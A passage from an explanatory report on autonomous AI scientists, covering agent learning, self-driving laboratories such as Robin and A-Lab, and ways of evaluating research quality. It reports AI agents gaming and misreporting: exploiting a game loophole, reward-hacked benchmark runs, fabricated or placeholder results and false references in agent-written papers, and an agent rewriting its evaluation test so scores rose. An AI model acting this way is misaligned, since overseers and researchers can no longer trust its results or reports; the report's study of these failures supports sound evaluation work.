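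The agent's memory still helped it get more out of old observations. Of the 21 answers that became correct after the third loop, 12 cited only evidence from earlier loops. Over the same period, its memory grew from 618 to 1,046 records and the agent reached 13 new places, but it uncovered none of the game's remaining rumours, which are short clues about other places. These results come from single runs, and Yu and Tian used the same two models as players and judges.

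### Learning from practice

The newest models do get better at a task by repeating it, but Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported in July little evidence of learning on its EBR-bench. The benchmark has models play Earthborne Rangers, a cooperative board game that mixes long-term strategy with turn-by-turn tactics and takes an experienced person two to four hours per playthrough. Scores had stayed flat over 30 playthroughs, far below those of expert players.

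GPT-6 Astra later scored above the median human on average, but that doesn't show it improved with practice. It got a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI banned in October. Ou found in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that the next models, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, were the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. So some models can now learn from experience without retraining.

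*EdgeBench*, a set of long tasks from the Seed team at the Chinese company ByteDance, supports the same conclusion. Agents' speed of learning from their environment doubled about every three months across generations of models. Both benchmarks give the agent feedback on its performance, and EBR-bench also lets it restart the same game. A research project may offer neither feedback nor a restart, and its results can mislead an agent that cannot tell whether the idea was false or the experiment was faulty.

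### When evidence contradicts the hypothesis

To correct a wrong hypothesis, an agent has to run a good test and then change its conclusion if the result contradicts it. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) checked whether agents did this in more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific domains. The tasks ranged from setting up molecular simulations to identifying unknown substances. A language model labelled each step of a run, for instance as stating a hypothesis, testing it or updating a belief, and marked which steps depended on which.

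| Pattern | Share of runs in which it appeared |
|---|---|
| The agent obtained a result and went on without using it | 68% |
| The agent stated a hypothesis without designing a test for it | 53% |
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| The agent revised a belief because evidence refuted it | 26% |
| Several independent tests supported one hypothesis | 7% |

The 68% figure is the share of runs in which the agent ignored at least one result, not the share of results ignored. Such runs were most common in routine workflows (82%), where many outputs may not matter, but they also made up 60% of runs that required forming and testing hypotheses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned the labels and was also one of the three models studied. The others were GPT-4o and GPT-OSS, so the rates describe an older generation of models.

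Changing the harness made little difference. A model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the choice between two harnesses for 1.5%. But both harnesses were simple loops for calling tools, so the comparison is weak evidence about more elaborate designs. Ríos-García and colleagues also gave agents the beginning of an earlier successful run. One or two steps helped in routine workflows, but on harder problems agents improved only after receiving almost the whole solution.

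An agent can plan without updating its beliefs. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) found that an agent built around planning spent 83% of the steps in its loop on tests and none on updating its beliefs.

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 test separately whether agents notice evidence and whether they act on it. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) altered the biological data that agents had to analyse. Harmless changes, such as shuffling the order of cells and genes, left 98% of answers the same, as did rerunning the agent. When the researchers removed the evidence for the correct answer, the Claude agents noticed the loss but still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. They had to choose one of the listed answers, and often reached it from memory or by ruling out the others. This forced choice partly explains the 77%, since agents could not say that the evidence was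 missing, but it does not explain why they often kept the same answer when the data pointed the opposite way.

*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) replayed 43 investigations up to the moment before the agent settled on a diagnosis, and gave the same records to seven models. A typical record held 22 experiments. In the easiest version a model saw one experiment, in the next it also had a working hypothesis to defend or revise, and in the hardest it had to find what mattered in the whole log. Comparing the versions helps distinguish a model that misreads an experiment from one that reads it correctly but keeps the wrong hypothesis. In the original investigations, agents had usually found evidence that could separate the rival explanations but often failed to act on it.

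## What changes when the experiments are physical?

An agent that tests its ideas in a laboratory gets far fewer results than one that runs programs, and each result is harder to interpret. But its measurements come from outside the model, which Ding and colleagues require of a validated loop. A few systems now use laboratory results to choose their next hypotheses, though people still do part of the work in the strongest cases.

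### How a self-driving laboratory works

A self-driving laboratory chooses, runs and analyses physical experiments within a fixed field, and uses the results to choose the next ones. King traces the design to the robot scientist Eve. A-Lab, which makes inorganic materials at the University of California, Berkeley and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, is a well-known example. In its best-known project, it worked as follows:

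1. People chose target compounds from a database of predicted materials, and a planner proposed a recipe for each, based on published ones.
2. Software turned the recipe into a protocol with exact amounts, temperatures and machine movements.
3. Robots mixed the powders and heated them.
4. An instrument measured how the product scattered X-rays.
5. Analysis software used the X-ray pattern to decide whether the product was the target compound.
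6. If it was not, the planner changed the recipe and the cycle began again.

A computational agent can often skip the second step because its code is already the protocol. In biology, this step is much of the work. According to *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026), an idea has to become specific samples, reagents, device actions and quality checks that still work on real instruments. *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) finds that early self-driving laboratories had a limited scope, connected poorly with other equipment and relied on human-written rules.

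### Fewer tests, and less information from each

A five-minute computation, such as a training run in Karpathy's autoresearch, allows 288 tests a day. A two-week laboratory test, or assay, allows 26 a year. The table shows the chance that at least one tested candidate is good, assuming the candidates are independent.

| Share of candidates that are good | 288 computations (one day) | 26 assays (one year) |
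|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | 23% |
| 5% | Over 99.9% | 74% |
| 10% | Over 99.9% | 94% |

A system can generate mostly bad candidates if its test is fast, but if the assay is slow, it has to raise the share of good ones before testing, through reading, reasoning or simulation. Some evidence suggests that models can do this. The biotechnology company Owkin had agents look for genes that cause a particular change in cells when switched off. Owkin's *Towards AI Scientists that learn from the lab* (2026) reports that agents given results after each round found 166% to 185% more such genes than random selection did. That gain combines what the models already knew about genes with what they learned from the results.

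Laboratories can also test many candidates at once. With 50 candidates in each two-week batch, a laboratory would test 1,300 a year, but it could use the results to revise its plans only 26 times. Batches therefore help more when the candidates are known in advance than when each hypothesis depends on the previous result.

Assays also give wrong results. Suppose an assay detects 80% of good candidates but also passes 5% of bad ones. Each positive result multiplies the odds that a candidate is good by 0.8/0.05, or 16. If one candidate in 100 is good before testing, a candidate's chance of being good changes with each positive result as follows.

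| Independent positive results | Chance that the candidate is good | Time, if run one after another |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | None |
| 1 | 14% | 2 weeks |
| 2 | 72% | 4 weeks |
| 3 | 98% | 6 weeks |

Ten samples from the same unhealthy batch of cells would not count as independent, because they may all be wrong in the same way. A poor design is also harder to repair afterwards. In the warm-up example, a researcher who doubts the baseline can tune it and rerun it within hours. A biologist who left out a control usually has to repeat the whole batch, because cells grown next month may behave differently.

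*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) argues that AI scientists in biomedicine, unlike those in mathematics and program search, must learn from feedback that is sparse, delayed and noisy. Most biomedical ideas are never tested. A result may arrive days or months after the decision that led to it, when the agent has made many others and its original session is long over. The result may also be wrong or fit several explanations.

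Zitnik proposes that AI keep a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it, and review its hypotheses as results accumulate, while scientists choose which experiments to run. Such a record would help when results are slow to arrive, since an agent's notes often lose the reasons for earlier decisions. It would not make results more frequent or reliable. Good records may also not be enough, since the agents that ignored their own results in the study by Ríos-García and colleagues did not have to wait weeks for them.

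### The yeast laboratory at Chalmers

In September 2026, Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden announced an AI scientist that studies yeast with little human help. Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, describes it as an updated version of Eve with language models and automated reasoning. Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026), with King as senior author, give the full design in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*.

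The system generates its hypotheses from a database of about 60,000 facts about yeast, without using a language model. A logic-based program finds patterns among the facts, and a statistical model links these patterns to amino acid levels measured in thousands of yeast strains. This produced 1,933 hypotheses, including one that cells with less arginine are more resistant to caffeine.

Agents running GPT-4o then design an experiment. One drafts several plans, another picks the best, and a third turns it into a file that machines can follow. Robots prepare the plates, grow the yeast for 20 hours and process the samples. A mass spectrometer measures the chemicals inside the cells.

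Each hypothesis has two parts. Adding a nutrient should raise its level inside the cells, and the higher level should change how well the cells withstand a stress such as caffeine. The system measures both effects and tests a control nutrient that should make no difference. If a prediction fails, these measurements can show which part was wrong, which helps distinguish a failed theory from a failed experiment.

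Of the nine hypotheses tested, three correctly predicted how resistance would change, three predicted the wrong direction, and the other three tests showed no clear effect. Where the effect was clear, the predictions did no better than a coin toss, although six results are a very small sample. The experiments still found previously unreported interactions.

Only the arginine hypothesis was right on both parts. Extra glutamate made cells more sensitive to the compound spermine, as predicted, but the glutamate level inside the cells did not clearly rise. Something the cells make from glutamate may be responsible for the added sensitivity. A system that measured only growth would have counted the glutamate hypothesis as fully confirmed.

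In one case, the system also responded to a physical result by changing its hypothesis, not just searching for the best setting. Glutamate had not affected cells treated with formic acid as predicted, so the system fitted a model to the data from that experiment to find which chemicals were associated with better growth. It then tested aminoadipate, the highest-ranked chemical that the laboratory had in stock. Growth under formic acid stress improved by about 7% for each millimole per litre added. The result needs some caution, because formic acid and aminoadipate are each toxic on their own and the aminoadipate level inside the cells did not rise as predicted.

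Two features of the system's design suit slow and noisy experiments. It searches its database before running anything, and for one hypothesis it found that an earlier control had tested it, with a negative result. It also runs many quality-control samples, which made up 336 of the 976 samples in the mass spectrometer.

### Robin's two rounds of drug tests

Robin looks for existing drugs that might treat a given disease. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, tested it on dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. The project had two rounds:

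1. Robin drew on 151 papers to propose ten disease mechanisms and a laboratory test for each. A language model compared them in pairs, and the winning idea was to help cells behind the retina clear away debris.
2. After a review of about 400 papers, it proposed 30 existing drugs and ranked them in the same way.
3. People tested the top five, and Robin's analysis agent found that a compound called Y-27632 increased the clearing of debris.
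4. Robin proposed an experiment to see which genes the compound affected. It found a threefold rise in the activity of a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells.
5. Robin proposed more drugs, and people tested ten. The best was ripasudil, a glaucoma drug that blocks the same enzyme as Y-27632.

The ranking matters because the laboratory can test so few drugs. On average, 7.25 of the model's top ten drugs were also in the human experts' top ten, more than twice the number expected by chance. This agreement doesn't show that either ranking predicts which drugs will work.

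Robin's analysis found that ripasudil increased the clearing of debris 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the same data found a 1.75-fold increase. Ghareeb and colleagues describe only one difference in method, a minimal correction for background signal, which doesn't seem to explain the gap. They also tested ripasudil at five times the concentration of Y-27632 and note that a definitive comparison of the two drugs would need more doses.

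The discovery is a fairly short step from earlier work. One of the papers Robin found had already reported the effect of Y-27632 on cells from human donors, though nobody had proposed ripasudil for this disease. *Nature* published the study in May 2026. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues have since added to *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (2025) that the published study includes tests on retinal stem cells taken from people, and a second candidate that works through the cells' daily rhythm. None of these tests can show whether a drug would protect anyone's sight.

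Both the Chalmers system and Robin used laboratory results to form new hypotheses, but they divided the work with people very differently.

| Work | What people did for the Chalmers system | What people did for Robin |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Set the organism, the types of hypothesis and the limits of the equipment | Named the disease |
| Choosing experiments | Checked each plan for safety | Picked drugs from the top of the ranked list |
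| Writing the protocol | Supplied standard protocols for the agents to adapt | Turned an outline into a full protocol and replaced one proposed material |
| Running the experiment | Made stock solutions and reference samples, and moved some plates | All of it |
| Analysing the data | Carried files between machines that were not on a network | Prepared the raw sequencing data and wrote instructions for the analysis agent |

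People also decided when Robin had found a good enough candidate. The software had little freedom to choose its next step. Robin's makers noticed that it nearly always used its tools in the same order, so they replaced the agent that chose the order with a fixed program.

The Chalmers system automated far more of the physical work, but for a narrower range of questions. GPT-4o also performed poorly on hypotheses that combined several conditions, sometimes reversing the direction of an effect. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may do better.

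### When the robots stop

Automated laboratories also break down in ordinary ways. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes nights at A-Lab, when the robots work unattended. If a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, the work stops, and the robots cannot always restart it. A graduate student gets an alert, checks the cameras and tries to fix the problem from home. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

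Even with these interruptions, A-Lab completes its cycles about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. A halt delays the work, but everyone can see that something has gone wrong. A misread measurement does more damage, because the laboratory keeps running and its next experiments build on the mistake.

### The dispute over A-Lab's new materials

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy et al., 2023) reported that A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu et al., 2024) examined the published data and concluded that none of the materials was new. It found problems in 35 of the 36 cases that the original paper classed as full successes.

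| Problem | Cases, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| No evidence that the atoms had the predicted arrangement, rather than a known one | 24 |
| The proposed structure fitted the X-ray pattern very poorly | 18 |
| The analysis used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| The material was already in a standard database | 3 |

The most common problem was that the predictions gave each element its own positions in the crystal, while in real crystals two elements often share the same positions at random. For a compound of magnesium, nickel and oxygen, the predicted order would have produced extra peaks in the X-ray pattern, but these were missing. The pattern matched a disordered mixture that chemists had studied for years. Several other products were probably compounds related to Naples yellow, a pigment known to the ancient Egyptians.

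For some compounds, the measurement could not have shown whether the tin and antimony atoms were ordered, because the two elements scatter X-rays so similarly that the pattern looks almost the same either way. Repeating the measurement would not have helped, so the laboratory would have needed a different one.

Leeman and colleagues also criticised the analysis for seeking evidence of the target compound without testing whether known compounds could also explain the pattern. An automated laboratory depends on software to interpret what its instruments record, and that software can be biased towards the expected answer, even though, as King observes, nature does not try to deceive scientists.

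Gerbrand Ceder, who runs A-Lab, had already replied in December 2023 to an early version of the criticism. According to Chemistry World, Ceder offered more data to support the results and agreed that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

In 2026, Szymanski and colleagues published an *Author Correction* explaining that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. The team had reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes; the other four were inconclusive. It also removed one compound from the discussion because the training data had included it by mistake. Outside reviewers assessed the reanalysis.

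The critics were therefore right that the paper had not shown the materials to be new to science. It is less clear how often the software identified its products correctly, because the team counts many more correct identifications than the critics do. In either case, people had to check the results by hand. The experiments took 17 days, and the correction took more than two years.

### More hypotheses than laboratories can test

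Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, argues that validation is becoming the bottleneck in science. Agents can produce many hypotheses at little cost, but testing them is still slow and expensive. The gap between generating and testing hypotheses is widening in most fields, according to the essay.

The microbiologist José Penadés and colleagues had spent most of a decade working out how some bacteria spread antibiotic resistance. Within two days, Co-Scientist, Google DeepMind's system for generating hypotheses, ranked their unpublished explanation first among five. That is impressive, but Penadés could immediately recognise the right answer only because his team had already done the experiments. A team without those results would have had five plausible explanations to test.

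Gary Peltz of Stanford University chose two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's choices helped, while two of Co-Scientist's did. Five drugs are too few to compare Peltz and Co-Scientist fairly, but picking promising drugs is valuable when each test is expensive.

By Amdahl's law, if laboratory work takes 80% of a project's time, an AI that did everything else instantly would make the project only 1.25 times as fast. An AI can save more time by choosing better experiments, so that fewer fail. Any further speedup requires more laboratory capacity, and many researchers already struggle to get time in the facilities they need. Google DeepMind wants governments to open public laboratories to more users and to build shared automated ones. The US National Science Foundation has committed $100 million to a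 network of such facilities. Google DeepMind has an interest in this, since it makes Co-Scientist and is investing in its own automated laboratory, but it acknowledges that automated laboratories are expensive, suit only some fields and are at an early stage.

Automation cannot make cells grow or chemicals react on demand. Even if everything else took no time, a laboratory that grows yeast for 20 hours per experiment could complete at most 438 rounds a year, compared with about 105,000 rounds if each experiment were a five-minute computation.

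## How can the quality of autonomous research be measured?

A proof checker or a laboratory assay can settle a single claim. To judge how good a system is at research in general, evaluators have to grade many pieces of work, often on questions with no known answer. They mostly use five methods, each of which can overestimate or underestimate the quality of the work.

| Method | What it measures | How a poor system can score well | How a good system can score badly |
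|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-metric benchmark | Progress towards a target that someone else chose | It has seen the answer, or exploits a loophole | It beats the reference solution but gets no credit for the margin |
| Blind peer review | Whether a few experts would accept the paper | Its makers submit many papers and report only the successes | It draws unsympathetic reviewers |
| AI reviewer | How convincing a model finds the paper | It writes polished papers about weak experiments | The reviewer inflates minor faults |
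| Expert rubric | Whether the work meets an expert's stated conditions | It meets them all without finding anything interesting | It answers the question in a way the rubric did not foresee |
| Grading by the authors of unpublished work | Whether the work makes progress on a real open question | Its approach happens to resemble the grader's | The grader prefers a different approach |

Methods of measuring research quality differ widely in the money and expert time they require. Rerunning a benchmark is cheap once its tests are written. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, ran four models three times each on 13 tasks for about $115. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents three outside AI reviewing tools, two of which are free and one of which costs $60 a review. The automated judge in *Into the Unknown* took 63 hours to grade 135 papers,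 about 28 minutes each, but Lee and colleagues first needed ten scientists to state their conditions and correct the rubrics. The shadow evaluations covered only two questions because experts need days to grade work related to their own unpublished papers. Peer review seems cheap to people who submit papers because volunteers do the reviewing.

### Benchmarks that stop separating the best agents

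A benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer separate the best systems. Dong and colleagues rescored published runs from eight benchmarks and found that much of the problem comes from the scoring, because most agent benchmarks reduce each run to a pass or a fail. The usual explanation is that the tasks have become too easy.

On SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on bugs from real software projects, the order of neighbouring agents in the ranking is noise. The top ten agents are within 3.6 percentage points of one another, and no two of them differ significantly. Neighbours are typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, which is much smaller than the error in the tests themselves. Stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's fixes that had originally passed.

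A pass mark also hides differences between scores above it. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests. Its top ten models fall into three distinct groups by contest score, but all ten tie when graded only on whether they beat the median human contestant. Raising the pass mark to the contest winner's score splits the newer models into two groups, but 89% of the older models then score zero on every task. A higher pass mark shifts the range of ability the test can measure but doesn't widen it.

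Dong and colleagues propose a graded score instead. If *J* is the measured quantity, such as a program's running time, then

score = log(*J* / *J*_base) ÷ log(*J*_ref / *J*_base)

where *J*_base is a baseline and *J*_ref is a strong reference solution. Scores below 0 count as 0, scores above 3 count as 3, and an invalid solution gets 0. Suppose the original program takes 80 seconds and an expert's version takes 40. An agent that gets the time down to 40 seconds scores 1, one that reaches 20 seconds scores 2, and one that reaches 10 seconds scores 3. A test that only asks for 40 seconds would treat all three alike.

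In the $115 experiment, three models had statistically equal pass rates but produced very different speedups on one task that all of them passed every time. Claude Opus 5 typically made the program 10.9 times as fast, while GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro made it 1.3 times as fast. The measurements also helped expose two runs that had passed by reward hacking, because their printed numbers stood out.

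This approach needs a quantity to measure. Only 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 have one, and many research questions do not.

### When the model has seen the answer

Contamination occurs when a model is trained on a benchmark's questions or answers. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model tested could reproduce the original human fix, or specific details of the problem text, for some tasks. This helped the models because some tests require details that the task description leaves out. A higher score may therefore reflect more exposure to the benchmark during training rather than better programming ability.

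To keep agents from relying on answers they have already seen, evaluators can use questions whose answers are not yet public, as Kirgis and colleagues did, or compare agents with a method they have never seen, as Owen and Bye did in InnovationEval. But this protection soon runs out. InnovationEval lost it when newer models came out, and one of the two papers behind the shadow evaluations has since become public. Testing next year's models fairly will require new questions, which may be easier or harder than the old ones, so it will be difficult to compare results over time.

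### How much chance there is in peer review

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees to measure how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports both results.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
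| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Share of rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The decisions are better than chance. In 2021, one committee was about three times as likely to accept a paper that the other had accepted as one that the other had rejected. But a single acceptance or rejection is weak evidence of a paper's quality, and greater selectivity does not make the decisions more reliable. When the 2021 committees chose papers to highlight as talks or spotlights, one picked 29 and the other 25, and they agreed on only three.

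Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, attribute the disagreement between committees to subjectivity in the reviewers' assessments in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The problem seems to have persisted. Using public ICLR scores, *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimates that two committees would have disagreed 20% to 25% of the time between 2017 and 2025, with no robust trend. The true figure may be higher, because the same method underestimated disagreement when Huang checked it against the 2021 experiment.

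Reviewers may also miss errors they would agree on if they saw them. NeurIPS asks them to examine a paper's main arguments but not to verify every line, and a made-up result can look like a real one.

### Unreported failures

Suppose a system writes ten weak papers, each with a 20% chance of acceptance. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one acceptance is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

A much better system, whose papers each have a 50% chance of acceptance, would get at least one of ten accepted 99.9% of the time. A reader who knows only that at least one paper was accepted therefore learns almost nothing about which system wrote it. The full record is far more informative, because five acceptances out of ten would be about nine times as likely from the better system.

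Kirgis and colleagues warn that developers can submit many papers and never disclose the rejections. Submitting ten papers is affordable, since agents in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* produced papers for about $9 each. METR (2026) also notes that reports of AI's contributions to research are biased towards successes. The makers of The AI Scientist reported all three of their workshop submissions, but they had chosen those three from a larger set of outputs.

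### What AI reviewers can and cannot judge

AI reviewers can write good criticism. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. On a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers could make at most five points per paper, while human reviews averaged about nine, so the models may have gained by leaving out their weaker points. Pairs of AI reviewers also overlapped on 21% of their points, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers, so a second AI reviewer adds less than a second person would.

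A reviewer that writes good criticism may still misjudge whether a paper should be accepted. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared average review scores with the decisions on 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had both human and AI reviews. When an accepted paper was paired with a rejected one, the accepted paper had the higher human score about 82% of the time and the higher AI score about 71% of the time. Matching a committee's decisions is only a rough sign of good judgement, because committees often disagree.

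AI reviewers may also favour AI writing. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), human reviewers gave human-written and AI-written research proposals similar scores, while two AI reviewers scored the AI-written ones about a point higher. Claude and ChatGPT each gave their highest scores to proposals by ChatGPT, so having one company's model review another's would not have removed the bias.

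### ResearchArena: the same papers with their files open

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, from May 2026, tested how much a reviewer can learn from a paper alone. Its software, ResearchArena, had three coding agents each write three papers in each of 13 areas of computer science, 117 in all. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer scored the papers without seeing anything else. Then the three agents reviewed every paper, including their own, with access to the code and logs. Finally, two of the study's authors inspected each paper and its files.

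| Agent | Average score, paper only | Average score, with code and logs | Papers that did not match their files | Papers with false references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% |

The automated reviewer that scored Claude Code's papers barely distinguishes good papers from bad ones. It scored accepted human papers only 0.25 points higher than rejected ones, while human reviewers had put them 1.52 points apart, and it would have accepted 52% of the papers that ICLR had rejected. Its scores are therefore weak evidence that Claude Code matches people, as it seemed to from the papers alone when compared with human submissions to ICLR 2025, which averaged 5.42 with the same reviewer.

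It would also have accepted 41% of Claude Code's papers. Once reviewers could open the files, almost all the papers fell below the acceptance threshold, and none of the 117 reached the standard of a top venue, according to the study. When the reviewer saw only the paper, Codex and Kimi Code scored higher on topics that needed GPUs. With the files open, all three agents scored higher on topics that didn't, where experiments are easier to run correctly.

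The files may not account for the whole drop in scores, because the reviewers and their instructions also changed, and no human papers went through the second review for comparison. The mismatches are firmer evidence, since the researchers checked them by hand. They also found that about half of the papers rested on too few experiments, for example, using only one small dataset or one random starting point, though this problem involves no dishonesty.

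An older result shows why access to the logs matters. In *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, carried out ten machine-learning projects and in eight of them reported results based on made-up or placeholder data. This often happened after an experiment crashed, and it continued even when the instructions forbade it. Human reviewers noticed some implausible numbers, such as a score of 0.65 for random guesses that should have scored about 0.5. An AI judge that could read the code and logs found more cases.

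That 80% rate comes from ten tasks and a long-outdated model. Such outright fabrication was rare among the newer agents in *Into the Unknown*.

### Rubrics and graders who know the question

A rubric breaks the question of whether a paper is good into smaller ones that a grader can check. Lee and colleagues group theirs under three conditions: the work must be honest, be complete, and meet the standard set by the scientist who proposed the project. Separating these helps because an honest paper with a weak result needs different improvements from an impressive one with false numbers.

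Grading with rubrics requires knowing in advance what a good answer must establish. In *Into the Unknown*, the scientists also chose the research direction, so the test measures whether an agent can carry out a promising project but not whether it can find one. A system trained against such rubrics might also learn to satisfy every item without producing anything a scientist would want to read.

Researchers who wrote an unpublished paper can judge work that nobody planned for, and they know which shortcuts look convincing but fail. The method's main weakness is that they may favour their own approach or mark down a paper because an AI wrote it. A second expert with no stake in the original work could show how much these biases matter. Kirgis and colleagues invite other experts to judge their released material.

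### Separating the model from the harness and the helpers

A score reflects the performance of a whole system, which includes a model, a harness and often some people. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) shows how hard it can be to separate the model's effect from the harness's. On the public leaderboard it examined, 11 of the 13 harnesses had results on only one benchmark, and 12 of the 54 models had results with only one harness.

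Suppose that model A scores 40 in harness X and model B scores 65 in harness Y. The 25-point gap could come from either the model or the harness. Testing the other two combinations would help to settle it:

| | Harness X | Harness Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 58 |
| Model B | 45 | 65 |

In this invented example, changing the harness adds 18 to 20 points, while changing the model adds only five to seven. When Kirgis and colleagues reran one of their experiments, they changed both the model and the harness, so the rerun could not show which change caused the differences between the runs.

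Agent results are also hard to compare over time. Dong and colleagues examined 57 model cards, the documents that companies publish with new models. In a typical card, only about a third of the agent results used the same benchmark, version, tasks and harness as the card for the company's previous leading model.

The most direct way to measure human help is to remove it and run the system again. The theorist who gave two models old notes on the 3SUM problem did this on a small scale, and both models succeeded with the notes but failed without them. When a rerun would cost too much, a log of every intervention at least lets readers judge which ones mattered. Instructions can also be a form of help. In Prime Intellect's speedrun, the agents' instructions included the fact that a better method existed, which a researcher working on an open problem usually does not know. The company disclosed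 this and published the harness, the agents' working notes and a record of every run.

### What a report on an autonomous system should disclose

- How many projects the system started, how many papers its makers submitted, and what happened to each, because ten weak papers will usually yield an acceptance.
- The code and raw logs behind every paper, because a reader of the paper alone can miss results that do not match the experiments.
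- The model's exact version, the end date of its training data and its access to the web, so that readers can judge whether it had seen the answer.
- The harness, with results for other combinations of model and harness where possible, because one score cannot separate their contributions.
- All human help, including hints in the instructions, repairs during the run and choices among outputs, because a few notes can turn failure into success.
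- Who or what graded the work, whether the grader knew its source, and how well the grader's verdicts agree with those of independent experts, because AI reviewers can favour AI writing and human reviewers often disagree.
- The measured quantities and their margins of error as well as pass rates, because two systems with the same pass rate can differ tenfold and two neighbours in a ranking may not differ at all.

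## Which designs might close the loop, and what is the evidence for them?

No design yet regularly produces results on open questions that meet the conditions for scientific closure. Several do seem to fix a particular fault, such as a search that gets stuck or a system that repeats its mistakes. The best evidence for a fix is an ablation, but few of these designs have one, and AI judges often did the scoring.

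### Searching more widely

A system that always builds on its best result so far can end up making small adjustments to one idea. The AI Scientist had a related problem, since its whole tree of experiments served a single idea. Sakana AI's successor to it runs several lines of research at once. Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Scientist*, describe how it works:

1. A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores candidates, or has an agent draft both from a short brief. A further program can score the winner on different data once the search is over.
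2. A controller starts several workers. In each cycle, one agent reads the record of earlier attempts and writes down a hypothesis that could fail, a plan and a rubric. It may not run experiments or change code.
3. Another agent writes and tests the code. The worker adopts the new program only if it is correct and scores higher than the old one. The harness records separately whether the attempt satisfied the rubric.
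4. The workers share their conclusions after each cycle. The harness can also clear their notes from time to time, so that old ideas don't bias new ones.
5. Agents run baselines and ablations on the winning program and write a paper.

In one project, such a search improved Doc-to-LoRA, a method that turns a document into a small set of adjustments to a language model's weights so that the model can answer questions without rereading the document. Doc-to-LoRA splits long documents into chunks and merges the adjustments for each chunk, which can mix up facts. The system tried changing the architecture, the training objective and the way of merging, but accuracy never rose above 51.7%. Letting the question determine which chunk's adjustments to use raised it to 90.8%, and two smaller changes raised it to 98.0%. The system had compared several explanations of the problem and found the one that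 mattered. However, the tests used only artificial documents with numbers planted in them.

The ablations used a different task, improving a program that trains a language model to solve mathematics problems, with three runs of each version. Two workers matched the best score of a single worker in less than half the time, but four did no better than two. Removing shared memory slowed the search but did not significantly change the final scores. These results are evidence that a little parallel work speeds up a search, but not that it leads to more original ideas, because the gains came mainly from combining published techniques.

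These ablations varied the workers, the memory and the model but kept the rubrics, so they do not show how much the rubrics help. The rubrics missed one fault. In two of three runs with the model Kimi K3, the agent changed the program's test to take a majority vote over several answers instead of marking a single one. This raised the score without improving the training. Nobody had written a rule against it, so the altered programs passed every automatic check, and Lange and colleagues found them only by inspecting the runs by hand.

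### Making lessons change later work

An agent can write down a lesson and then ignore it, because nothing it does later depends on the note. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Sibyl-AutoResearch*, count a lesson as learned only if the project's files link what went wrong, how that information was passed on, and what the system did differently afterwards. Their system, Sibyl, sorts lessons by type and adds them to the instructions of the agents that need them, so a lesson about experiments goes to the agents that plan and run experiments. If a problem keeps recurring, Sibyl can change its own procedures, for instance by adding a compulsory check.

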